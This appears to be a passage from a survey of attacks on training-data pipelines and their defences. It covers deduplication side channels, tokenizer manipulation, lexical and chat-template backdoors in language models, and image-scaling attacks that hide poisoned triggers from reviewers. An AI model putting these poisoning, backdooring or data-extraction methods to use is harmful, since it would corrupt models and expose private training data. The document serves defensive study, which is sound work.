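*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes a spam filter that stores its list of approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer who sends test messages to his own account can learn which unapproved addresses get through, and after a few tests may be able to predict many more. The equivalent attack on deduplication would be learning to write text that sets the bits needed to make the software discard somebody's original page.

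Hash bands can also miss a true near-duplicate. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, showed how to find such a miss quickly. Their attacker starts with a query near a stored item that has no other close neighbours, and flips one bit of the query at a time until the search no longer finds the item. Every hash function that still matched before the last flip must depend on that bit. The attacker keeps that bit flipped, restores the others, and repeats until no function matches, although the query is still close to the item. If the search normally fails with probability δ, random guessing takes about 1/δ attempts, while this method needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The proof covers bit strings that differ in a few positions, so it doesn't carry over directly to MinHash, which compares sets.

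MinHash fingerprints can also estimate how many distinct items a set contains. Ahmadian and Cohen (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, attacked these estimates by collecting them for random sets, scoring each item by the average estimate for the sets that included it, and combining the items with the most extreme scores. For HyperLogLog, a widely used method of this kind, 4k queries, where k is the number of values in the fingerprint, were enough to push an estimate off by 40%. Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *One Attack to Rule Them All*, proved that roughly k² adaptive queries defeat a broad family of fingerprints that includes MinHash, whatever formula turns the fingerprint into an estimate.

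| Attack | Does the attacker need the seed? | Repeated answers? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image collisions (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer) | No seed exists, but he needs the hash function | No | Pairs of ImageNet photographs |
| False matches in Bloom filters (Naor and Yogev) | No | Yes | Proof |
| Missed neighbours (Kapralov and colleagues) | No | Yes | Proof and tests on strings of bits |
| Wrong counts (Ahmadian and Cohen) | No | Yes, with the same seed throughout | Proof and tests on HyperLogLog |

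None of the four has been demonstrated on a training corpus. Those that need repeated answers are poorly suited to web crawls, because a developer deduplicates a snapshot once and doesn't answer queries. The attacker's only feedback is a released corpus, where he can see months later which of his pages survived.

A known seed would remove this obstacle, because the attacker could run the deduplication software himself as often as he liked. Ahmadian and Cohen describe how a small part of a set determines its whole MinHash fingerprint, which he could also exploit. With FineWeb's settings, at most eight 5-grams determine a band. An attacker who knew which eight could in principle write a page that shares little else with the target and still matches it. This is an inference from how MinHash works, and Beam's second check would reject such a match.

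### Using deduplication to find out what is in the data

The best-tested attack on deduplication, by Debenedetti and colleagues, reveals private data instead of corrupting a model. The attacker has a picture, such as a medical scan, and wants to know whether it was in a model's training set. He can plant a few pictures in that set and later query the trained model.

Suppose the developer deletes every copy of a duplicated picture. An attacker who wants to know whether a particular picture is in the training data can plant an exact copy of it with a wrong label. If the original is in the data, deduplication removes both, and the model never learns the wrong label. Otherwise, the planted copy stays and the model learns that label. The attacker then only has to check whether the model has learned the odd label he chose, which is much easier than detecting an ordinary training example.

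A keep-one rule weakens this attack, because the planted copy has a 50% chance of being the one that survives. For near-duplicate removal, Debenedetti and colleagues got around the problem by planting several pictures that are each similar to the target but not to one another. The software they attacked, the open-source library imagededup, treats two pictures as duplicates if the cosine of their embeddings is at least 0.9. If the target's embedding is (1, 0, 0, …), the planted pictures should have embeddings such as

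(0.9, 0.436, 0, 0, …), (0.9, 0, 0.436, 0, …), (0.9, 0, 0, 0.436, …)

Each has length 1, because 0.9² + 0.436² ≈ 1. The cosine with the target is 0.9, which is high enough to count as a duplicate, but the cosine between any two planted pictures is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low. The planted pictures therefore all survive if the target is absent, but if it is present, it links them into one group of duplicates and the software keeps only one picture from the group.

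The researchers made the pictures by adjusting pixels over 1,000 steps until the embeddings came close to these values. They put a small checkerboard in the corner of each picture to help the model memorise it. The embeddings didn't match the values exactly, but on average about six of eight pictures survived deduplication when the target was absent and one when it was present.

The researchers tested the attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They picked 250 targets, made one to eight planted pictures for each, and trained models for 100 passes over the planted pictures plus a random half of the photographs. The attacker also trained models with and without the planted pictures to learn how their outputs differ. The table shows the share of targets in the training data that the attacker correctly identified as present while wrongly flagging 0.01% of the absent ones. Truth Serum, an earlier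 attack, also plants mislabelled copies but wasn't designed to exploit deduplication.

| Deduplication rule | Truth Serum | New attack | Pictures planted per target in the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | – | – |
| Delete all copies | 79.3% | 98.0% | 1 |
| Exact copies, keep one | 31.8% | 40.9% | 1 |
| Near-duplicates, keep one | 0.0% | 90.4% | 8 |

Without planting anything, an attack identified less than 3% under every rule. Deduplication, which developers use partly to protect privacy, therefore made these models leak far more.

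The attacker doesn't need to know much about the software. One mislabelled exact copy works to some extent under every rule. For the attack with eight pictures, the attacker must guess the threshold, but a guess of 0.9 works for any true threshold above 0.81 and up to 0.9. If a developer uses the same settings for several training runs, the attacker may also be able to measure the threshold in one run and exploit it in the next.

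### The text version and broken privacy guarantees

The text version of the attack targets pipelines that cut any run of k tokens that also appears elsewhere. The attacker knows every word of a document except one, such as the diagnosis on a medical form. For each possible diagnosis, he plants k short texts. Each contains a different k-token stretch of the form, with that diagnosis filled in, between two marker phrases that he uses only for that diagnosis.

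If a guessed diagnosis is right, its stretches of text match the real form, so the pipeline cuts them out and leaves the two markers side by side. Otherwise, the stretches match nothing and stay in place. The attacker then checks which pair of adjacent markers the trained model assigns the highest probability. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this attack but give no success rate.

The researchers measured how deduplication affects differential privacy, which limits any one example's influence. That limit covers only the training step, so it applies to the data left after deduplication. They planted 256 near-copies of one picture, so that adding or removing that picture changed 256 examples in the deduplicated data. When the privacy limit for the training step was ε = 1, the true ε for the whole system was at least 7.5. At ε = 7.5, one example can make some results about 1,800 times as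 likely, compared with 2.7 times at ε = 1.

Defences against poisoning can leak information in the same way if they remove examples that resemble one another. Debenedetti and colleagues tested FoolsGold, a defence for models that many users train jointly. It gives less weight to users who send similar updates. An attacker who joined with pictures of the same person as the target user could tell with 85% accuracy whether that user was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who did not exploit the defence.

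Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication. Models are much more likely to memorise text or pictures that are repeated in their training data, and anyone can exploit this without adding anything to that data. The side channel, by contrast, works only for an attacker who already has the target and can get pictures into the training set. Training with differential privacy also depends on deduplicated data, because its protection weakens exponentially with the number of copies.

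The experiments also favoured the attacker in some respects. The models were small and were trained 100 times on every picture that passed a single filter. A language model trained on most web pages only once or a few times would memorise a planted example less reliably, and other filters might remove the example before training.

### Defences at this stage

The easiest defence is a secret random seed, changed for each snapshot, so that an attacker can't compute fingerprints in advance or reuse what they learned from an earlier release. For Bloom filters, Naor and Yogev proved that encrypting each item with a secret key before storing it stops an attacker from finding false matches more often than by chance. This takes almost no extra memory, and their version runs about as fast as an ordinary filter because most modern processors have built-in instructions for the encryption.

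The guarantee does not extend to a stricter test, in which the attacker can decline to guess when he is not confident. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, proved that a standard filter with a keyed hash fails this test. A different design by Naor and another colleague passes it. For fingerprints that are queried many times, Cohen and colleagues describe a defence that keeps several copies with independent seeds and uses one at random to answer each query. With k copies, the defence is guaranteed only for a number of queries proportional to k².

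A secret seed protects only against attackers who need to predict the hashes. Changing the seed doesn't stop real near-copies from matching or make thoroughly rewritten text match. It doesn't stop the side channel either, because the planted pictures really are similar to the target. Choosing the similarity threshold at random doesn't help much, because most of the planted pictures still work when the attacker's guess of the threshold is off by 2%. Training on a random part of the data could defeat an attacker who plants one copy, but Debenedetti and colleagues expect it to weaken an attack with several planted pictures only slightly.

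A second check that compares the full documents, like Beam's, catches false matches caused by the hashing itself. It takes little compute because it runs only on candidate pairs. Beam's developers still accept some wrong removals in exchange for speed.

For planted near-copies, the choice of which copy to keep matters more. A developer could keep the version Common Crawl captured first, since an attacker can rarely publish a copy before the original exists. This would fail for pages the crawler reached late, and it would keep outdated versions of pages whose owners had corrected them. The software could also compare the copies in a cluster before discarding any, and flag those that differ in a name or a number, though many would differ for harmless reasons such as dates, prices and visitor counts.

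Stricter deduplication would remove more repeated poison but also damage the corpus. After deduplicating each FineWeb snapshot, Penedo and colleagues tried four more methods, including keeping one document per web address and removing every repeated line. These methods removed between 71.5% and 85% of the remaining tokens, and models trained on the results were consistently worse. None of the methods would have caught text that is newly generated for each visitor.

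## What can an attacker do through the tokenizer?

Documents that pass filtering and deduplication go through the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers a model trains on. The tokenizer discards nothing, but developers build it from data, so an attacker may be able to influence it or learn from it.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by merging characters that often occur next to each other. Given the training text "hat that that chat than", the algorithm splits the words into letters, counts the adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats.

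| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | Text after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + a | 5 | ha-t, t-ha-t, t-ha-t, c-ha-t, t-ha-n |
| 2 | ha + t | 4 | hat, t-hat, t-hat, c-hat, t-ha-n |
| 3 | t + hat | 2 | hat, that, that, c-hat, t-ha-n |

The vocabulary now contains the single letters plus "ha", "hat" and "that". The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "what" becomes "w" and "hat". Real tokenizers usually start from bytes instead of letters and stop merging once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The ten models that Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested for *GlitchPatch* have vocabularies of between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens.

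An attacker can exploit each part of this process. Any string that occurs often enough becomes a token, whoever wrote it. The order of the merges shows which pairs were common in the training text. The model receives only numbers, so anyone who changes the list that links them to strings changes the input the model receives for a given text.

### Tokens that a model hardly trains on

If a string is common in the tokenizer's training data but filtering later removes it from the model's training data, the model has a token that it hardly trains on. The model's output can become erratic when a user enters that string.

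In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such under-trained tokens. A model adjusts each token's embedding during training, and the embeddings of tokens that rarely occur tend to stay small or resemble one another. The researchers prompted each model to repeat its most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was under-trained by this measure.

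They found several sources of these tokens:

- **Usernames.** GPT-2's tokenizer has tokens for Reddit users, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". That token failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse the tokenizer but trained on different data.
- **Advertising.** GPT-4o's tokenizer has tokens that apparently come from Chinese lottery adverts.
- **Single documents.** The tokenizer data for StarCoder2 is public, so the researchers could trace some of its tokens. One document that demonstrated long variable names in Java produced several, and a list of Wordle solutions produced others.

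None of these cases appears to be an attack on a tokenizer. Spammers repeat adverts for other reasons. But the StarCoder2 tokens show that one repetitive document in the tokenizer's training data can be enough to create a token. The attacker's gain would be modest, because the token's string causes trouble only when somebody enters it and the model's own training data contains little of it.

It is unclear how much of the Chinese spam OpenAI filtered out before training. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports a Princeton researcher's view that the tokens are a sign of poor cleaning of the Chinese data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a test that asked GPT-5 to translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens. The model translated some correctly every time but never got others right, which suggests that its training data still contained some of the spam.

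Bad tokens can outlast the model they were made for because developers reuse tokenizers. The documentation for OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models describes their tokenizer as an extension of GPT-4o's. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined nine vocabularies used by 23 models and found that polluted Chinese tokens were widespread.

Tang and colleagues got much higher figures with a broader test, which counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's were faulty. Many of these tokens are probably well trained, since models often make mistakes in spelling and counting.

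Deleting the merges that create faulty tokens fixed 37% of those tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, but it broke so many normal tokens that the total number of faulty ones rose. Without the merge for "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues instead leave the tokenizer unchanged and replace each faulty token in the input with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. They search for the best sequence in advance. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the faulty tokens and broke no normal ones.

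Land and Bartolo recommend preventing the problem by training the tokenizer on data that resembles the model's training data and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run. They also suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count, which would make a deliberate attack harder.

### When the filter and the model get different text

A filter protects a model only if it checks the text the model trains on. An attacker can get a banned word past a word list by breaking it up with invisible characters or by using a look-alike letter from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), which examines weaknesses between the stages of language-model systems, warns that filters can miss content when a crafted string and its tokens don't correspond as expected.

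If a disguised word reaches the tokenizer unchanged, it splits into unusual tokens, and the model may learn little about the normal word. But if a clean-up step removes the disguise after the filter and before the tokenizer, the word gets past the filter and the model trains on its normal form.

Models can cope with many unusual ways of splitting text into tokens. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) split Qwen-2-7B's prompts into single characters. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 65.6% to 62.4%, although its translations from Czech got much worse. A filter that looks for particular tokens could therefore miss a word that the model still understands.

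Some splits do mislead models, and *Tokenization Matters!* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. If a writer leaves out the space in "moves table", a tokenizer may produce "move" and "stable". The problem is worse in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The researchers generated 8,000 Chinese test sentences and kept 231 that were good at causing errors, so these failures are probably rare in ordinary text.

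Preprocessing can also add invisible characters by accident. Land and Bartolo found some in tokens of Cohere's Command R models and traced them to an open-source tool for processing Wikipedia, which turned pictures of the English flag into emoji.

The usual defence is Unicode normalisation, which replaces variants of a character, such as full-width letters, with a standard form. Common versions leave Cyrillic look-alikes and some invisible characters in place, so a developer needs extra rules for those. Applying these rules to the whole corpus would corrupt text in Persian and several Indian languages, which need certain invisible characters for correct spelling. A developer can avoid this by running the filter on a normalised copy and training on the original. Land and Bartolo recommend preprocessing the tokenizer's training data, the model's training data and users' input in the same way.

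A mismatch can also work against the attacker. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) reports that its backdoor's success collapses when the victim's tokenizer differs from the one the attacker assumed. Bouaziz and colleagues, whose poison consists of carefully chosen tokens, also assume that the attacker knows the tokenizer, and they did not establish whether the poison works with a different one. Keeping the tokenizer secret would therefore hinder attacks that depend on exact tokens, but it should matter much less for false claims in ordinary prose.

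### Control strings in crawled text

Tokenizers reserve some tokens for control, such as the one that marks the end of a document and those that mark whose turn it is in a conversation. Each has a written form that anyone can type on a web page. If the tokenizer converts that written form into the real control token, an attacker could make one page look like two documents, or make a comment look like part of a conversation with the model.

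Land and Bartolo found that some control tokens that should have been completely untrained had apparently occurred in training. They suspect that the strings for these tokens appeared in code and in guides to language models, and that the tokenizers accepted them as real control tokens. This was also an accident, and it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve.

A pipeline can neutralise these strings by deleting them, or by having the tokenizer split them into ordinary tokens, as it does other text. The training software then adds the real control tokens itself. Splitting is better for text about language models, because it keeps the text intact.

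Searching for the written form of control tokens does not catch every case. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for one particular byte and substitutes the end-of-document token whenever that byte occurs. Ordinary text rarely contains the byte, but an attacker could include it. Developers can find such faults by tokenizing every possible byte and checking that none produces a control token.

### Tampered tokenizer files

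An attacker who can't influence a tokenizer's training data may still be able to alter the finished tokenizer file. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who downloads a public model, changes its tokenizer and publishes the result under an attractive name. The model's weights stay the same, so checking them doesn't reveal the change.

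The attack has two versions. In the first, the attacker swaps the entries of two words in the tokenizer's dictionary. To choose the replacement for a group of trigger words, he averages their embeddings, finds a word with the opposite meaning, and picks tokens close to that word. In the paper's example, a sentence describes Joe Biden as one of the most unpopular presidents. After the swap, a sentiment classifier labels the sentence positive, and a model's translation describes him as popular. In the second version, the tokenizer inserts an extra token before a trigger. When it inserts one before "Joe Biden", a program that finds names in text no longer recognises his.

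Huang and colleagues tested nine models on sentiment analysis, name recognition and translation, and report that both versions were effective. But a swap affects both words, so the model also misreads the replacement word, which could reveal the attack. The attack changes how a model behaves in use, and would affect training only if a developer prepared new training data with the tampered file.

Cruder tampering can also go unnoticed if a developer runs only multiple-choice tests. When Sawada and Goyal shuffled Qwen-2's merges, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 65.6% to 61.7%, but its score for how closely its longer texts resembled human writing fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

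More recent attacks target the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model receives. *BadTemplate* (2026) hides a backdoor in the template inside the tokenizer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) hides one in the template inside a GGUF file, a popular format that stores an open model's weights and template together. The malicious code adds fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

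Land and Bartolo recommend checking for configuration errors by converting every token to text and back. This check would miss a swap, because the altered dictionary is consistent with itself. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash with one from the original developer would catch any change, unless that developer is the attacker.

### What the merge order reveals

Companies often publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for. Hayase, Liu and colleagues showed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that the merge list reveals the mix of languages and kinds of text in the tokenizer's training data.

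At each step, the pair that the algorithm merged must have been at least as common as every other pair. If αᵢ is the share of category i in the training data and cᵢ(p) is the frequency of pair p in that category, then

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(any other pair)

Suppose that in English, pair A occurs 10 times per thousand and pair B twice, while in code A occurs once and B 13 times. If the algorithm merged B first, the share of code x must satisfy 2(1 − x) + 13x ≥ 10(1 − x) + x, so x is at least 40%. Thousands of merges give enough such conditions to determine the mix. The researchers estimate the frequencies from their own samples, so they allow small violations and look for the shares that minimize the total violation.

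The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes of data. For mixes of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the best alternative method. For mixes of five kinds of English text, such as books and Wikipedia, it was about 1.4 points. They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English.

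Sawada and Goyal propose splitting text without the merge list, so that developers don't have to publish it. The simplest method takes the longest token that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on the rest of the word. Without retraining, Qwen-2's MMLU score rose from 65.6% to 70.5%, but its score for translation from Czech fell from 0.69 to 0.63. A developer would also have to renumber the tokens, because the numbers usually follow the merge order.

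### What rare tokens reveal

Even when the merge order is hidden, an attacker can see which tokens exist and use them to infer whether a particular dataset was in the training data. Suppose a string needs 100 occurrences to become a token. If one website contains it 40 times and all the other data 70 times, it becomes a token only if the website is included. Common strings would become tokens either way, so they reveal little about whether the website was included.

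Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) first tested this idea in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. The attacker trains his own tokenizers with and without a website's text, notes which tokens depend on that text, and looks for them in the target tokenizer. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a website in the training data scores higher than one that isn't, where guessing gives 0.5. With 4,133 websites, the best attack reached 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 for 200,000. The attack works better on larger vocabularies because they include rarer strings.

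*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) raised these figures to 0.750 and 0.875 with an attack that measures how much of a website's text consists of rare tokens. The attacker needs at most 20 tokenizers of their own, compared with 96 in the earlier attack. With the larger vocabulary, the attack identified 36.8% of the included websites while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

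Tong and colleagues proposed removing tokens that occur fewer than a minimum number of times. With a minimum of 64, the AUC of their own attack on the largest vocabulary fell from 0.771 to 0.717, and the tokenizer needed about 0.5% more tokens for English Wikipedia text. Jain and colleagues tested this and other defences against an attacker who knows which defence the developer used:

| Defence | AUC of the best attack |
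|---|---|
| Minimum count of 64 | 0.761 |
| Minimum count of 256 | 0.591 |
| Removing tokens typical of the websites | 0.694 |
| Randomising the merge order | 0.712 |
| Limiting each website's contribution | 0.725 |

The only defence that brought the attack close to random guessing removed about 115,000 tokens, more than half the vocabulary. Jain and colleagues did not test applying differential privacy to the counts during tokenizer training.

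In both studies, the attacker knew how the target tokenizer had been trained and could sample similar data. A positive result shows only that a website was in the tokenizer's training data. The model may have been trained on different data, especially if its developer reused another company's tokenizer.

### Recovering a secret vocabulary

Keeping the tokenizer secret makes these attacks harder, but Debenedetti and colleagues showed how to recover its vocabulary by querying the model. Their attack exploits the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Some systems silently cut off the start of any input that exceeds it.

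An attacker can test whether a string is a single token in a model with a context window of N tokens. He writes that his favourite colour is red, adds 3N/4 copies of the string, and asks for the colour. If the string is one token, everything fits and the model answers "red". If it is two, the copies take up 1.5N tokens and push the colour out of the window. Every BPE token longer than one byte consists of two shorter tokens, so the attacker can start with single bytes and test pairs of known tokens to find longer ones.

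Recovering GPT-2's whole vocabulary took about 820 million queries. Finding out how the tokenizer splits a given text takes far fewer, roughly 30,000 per megabyte, so a limit on queries would stop the full attack more easily than a targeted one. Long context windows also make the attack harder, since a window of a million tokens needs 750,000 copies of the string in each query. Rejecting long inputs instead of cutting them off would not help, because the attacker can infer from a rejection that the padding was too long. If a service reports the number of tokens for billing, the attacker doesn't need to pad the input.

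## What can image resizing hide from the people who check the data?

Software shrinks most pictures before a model trains on them, but people who check the data usually look at the original files. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters a picture so that it shows something else when shrunk. The reviewer therefore approves the file without seeing the picture the model trains on.

### Why shrinking can change a picture

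When software shrinks a picture from 896 to 224 pixels a side, each pixel in the small picture replaces a 4 × 4 block of 16 pixels in the large one. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one of the 16 and ignores the rest. Simple bilinear scaling averages about four, and area scaling averages all 16.

Suppose an attacker wants a block of 16 white pixels, each with a brightness of 255, to become a single black pixel when the image is shrunk. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies just one pixel from the block, so he only has to blacken that one, and the block still looks nearly white in the original. Area scaling averages all 16, so one black pixel lowers the result only to 239, a very light grey. To get black, he would have to blacken the whole block, which anyone could see.

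Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to this uneven use of pixels. They give an upper limit for the share r of source pixels that affect the result. For a square picture, it is

r ≤ σ² / β²

Here β is the scaling ratio (896/224 = 4 in the example) and σ is the width, in pixels, of the window the method averages over. An attacker can reduce the share by using a larger picture. The table applies the formula to the window widths the team found in the source code of three widely used libraries.

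| Method | OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14, 896 to 224 | The same, 2,240 to 224 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 6.25% | 1% | 6.25% and 1% |
| Bilinear | 25% | 4% | 100% at both sizes |
| Bicubic | 100% | 16% | 100% at both sizes |
| Area | 100% | 100% | 100% at both sizes |

Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods read every pixel because they widen the window as the ratio grows. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, the true share of pixels read can be lower than the table shows. When the ratio is a whole number, TensorFlow's bilinear and bicubic methods give the neighbouring pixels a weight of zero and read only one pixel per block. OpenCV's methods do the same when the ratio is an odd whole number. An attacker who chooses the image's size can therefore pick a ratio at which only one pixel per block is read.

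### How an attacker builds the picture

The attacker starts with a source picture S, which the reviewer should see, and a target picture T at the model's input size. He then looks for a change Δ to the source that solves

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The term ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, so a small value keeps the altered picture close to the source. The condition requires every pixel of the shrunken version to be within a small tolerance ε of the target. All pixels must also stay within the valid range of 0 to 255.

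This is easier than fooling a neural network, because shrinking only multiplies the picture A by fixed weights:

scale(A) = L · A · R

The matrices L and R depend on the scaling method and the image's sizes before and after scaling, so the attacker can calculate them in advance. The only thing he needs to know about the model is its input size.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017), a preliminary paper, described the attack with a few examples. In one, a picture of sheep turned into one of a white wolf when the deep learning software Caffe shrank it. The paper already presented the attack as a way to evade human inspection of training data.

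Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack and tried it on image recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. How these services shrink pictures isn't public, so the team designed 150 test pictures, each with four hidden images that would appear only under particular settings, and inferred the settings from the results. The team then hid a sheep in 935 unrelated pictures. Three of the services labelled every picture as a sheep or a goat, and Microsoft's tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

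Someone who poisons training data can't run such tests, so he has to guess the settings or read them in published code. Xiao and colleagues explain that cropping or blurring a picture before shrinking it also interferes with the pixels the attack relies on, and that the attacker can compensate only if he knows the exact operation. Developers who crop training pictures at random before resizing them should therefore be hard to attack.

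### Poison that a reviewer can't see

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested whether resizing can hide poison without weakening it. They trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Because these photographs are only 32 pixels square, they enlarged them to 256 pixels a side so that they could shrink them back to 32 with TensorFlow's bilinear scaling.

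The researchers used a black square in the lower-left corner as the trigger for their backdoor, and hid it so that it appeared only after the picture was shrunk. They also changed the labels of the poisoned pictures to the class that the trigger should produce. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the model gave the attacker's label to almost every test picture with the square. Hiding the square did not reduce this success rate, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The full-size pictures had some odd noise in the corner, which a reviewer could miss in a quick check.

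However, the wrong labels would give that reviewer another clue. An image of a ship labeled "dog" looks like a mistake whether or not it contains a square.

An attacker can hide a whole picture inside another, so that it appears only when the image is resized. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face recognition system. The attacker adds black-framed glasses to photographs of Alice and Bob, then hides each photograph inside one of the system's administrator. A reviewer sees the administrator with the correct label, but the model trains on the resized pictures of Alice and Bob and learns to associate the glasses with the administrator. Anyone who wears such glasses may then pass as the administrator.

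Quiring and Rieck also tested an attack that keeps the correct labels. Its goal is to make the model mistake one particular picture, such as a photograph of a dog, for a cat. The attacker blends the dog faintly into many pictures of cats:

poisoned picture = 0.3 × dog + 0.7 × cat

A reviewer could normally see the faint dog, but the scaling attack hid it until the image was shrunk. At full size, the change looked like faint noise, which the researchers considered imperceptible even on close inspection. In tests on 50 random pairs of classes, hiding the change this way lowered the attack's success rate only slightly.

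These tests favoured the attacker. The scaling ratio was 8, a whole number, so TensorFlow would have read only one pixel in 64. The researchers also assumed the attacker knew the scaling method and the input size, as an insider might. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence in 2019 that anyone had poisoned a public dataset this way.

The attack is most useful against datasets that people check, such as medical scans or hand-labelled photographs. It is less useful against datasets of billions of web images, which nobody looks through. If an automatic filter, such as a caption filter, shrinks pictures in the same way as the training software, it scores the hidden picture, so the decoy would not help.

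### How well people spot altered pictures

Quiring, Klein and colleagues asked 36 people what they could see in altered pictures. When the attack targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow and the scaling ratio was above 5, the participants missed most of the hidden pictures. When it targeted Pillow's bilinear or bicubic scaling, they always saw the hidden picture, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

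*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024) studied whether people suspect tampering when nobody has told them to look for it. The 78 participants, mostly students, had about three years of computer science on average. They had to work out why a model was bad at telling cats from dogs, and could blame the model, its settings or the training pictures. Every training picture they saw contained a scaling attack with deliberately strong traces.

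Most participants suspected the training pictures, but only two said somebody had tampered with them. Five mentioned noise. Others complained that the dogs had too many cat features, so some may have noticed traces of the hidden animal without recognising an attack.

The researchers then explained the attack and showed the participants three altered and four clean pictures. On average, participants picked out 57% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 37% of the clean ones. At these rates, a team reviewing its data would throw out more than a third of its clean pictures and keep over 40% of the altered ones. Professionals might do better, since the participants had less than half a year of industry experience on average.

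### Detection by software

A common type of detector shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A clean picture becomes blurred but stays similar, while an altered one turns into the hidden picture. Kim and colleagues combined this method with two others and reported 99.9% accuracy. But Quiring and Rieck found that two detectors of this type could not detect the hidden black squares, because the rest of the picture stays the same.

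Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared 19 detectors, including several of their own. For each vulnerable scaling method, they used 585 altered pictures and 585 clean ones, and they set each detector to raise about 1% false alarms. Their own detectors work in two ways:

- **Frequency analysis** looks for regular patterns. The attacker has to change pixels at regular intervals, which produces peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. The defender can calculate where these peaks should be from the sizes before and after shrinking.
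- **Repair and compare** replaces every pixel that the scaling method reads with a value from its neighbourhood. A clean picture hardly changes, but an altered one does.

The table shows the accuracy of some of the detectors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Whole picture hidden | Small black square hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: position of the peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Frequency: strength of the peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
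| Repair and compare the whole picture | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Repair and compare in small patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare brightness | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| Counting peaks (Kim and colleagues) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Counting peaks in an image's frequency spectrum failed because ordinary photographs can have them too. The newer detectors check only the frequencies where an attack would produce peaks.

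An attacker who knows about frequency analysis can evade it. When the researchers reduced the suspicious frequencies to a fifth of their strength, the accuracy of the peak-strength detector fell to 63% for whole pictures and 49% for small triggers. This also lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 84% for whole pictures, but the rate for small triggers stayed at about 77%. Adding false peaks defeated the peak-position detector.

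Repairing and comparing should be harder to evade, because the attacker would also have to change the surrounding pixels, and people would notice. For whole pictures, this conclusion rests on earlier tests of the same repair method. For small triggers, the researchers concede that an attacker could spread the trigger over several patches. They did not test this attack. They recommend using both approaches. A small trigger from an attacker who knows the defences is still the hardest case.

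False alarms would also be a problem in a large dataset. At a rate of 1%, a scan of DataComp's 12.8 billion image-text pairs would flag about 128 million clean pictures.

### Scaling methods that prevent the attack

Preventing these attacks is more reliable than detecting them, because scaling is simple enough to analyse completely. The easiest defence is area scaling, which gives every pixel equal weight. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks to defeat it. Both produced the attacker's intended picture after shrinking, but that picture was also visible at full size in every case. One attack usually changed about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%.

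Area scaling can blur details, and traces of a failed attack can still confuse a classifier. An alternative is to repair the picture before scaling it, by replacing each pixel that the scaling method reads with the median of its neighbours. This stopped every attack in the tests, and the classifier recognised the original content at least 99.6% of the time. On clean pictures, the classifier was almost as accurate as without the repair. An attacker who knew about the repair had to change about 40% of the pixels around each one that the scaling method reads, and changing 20% already left clear traces.

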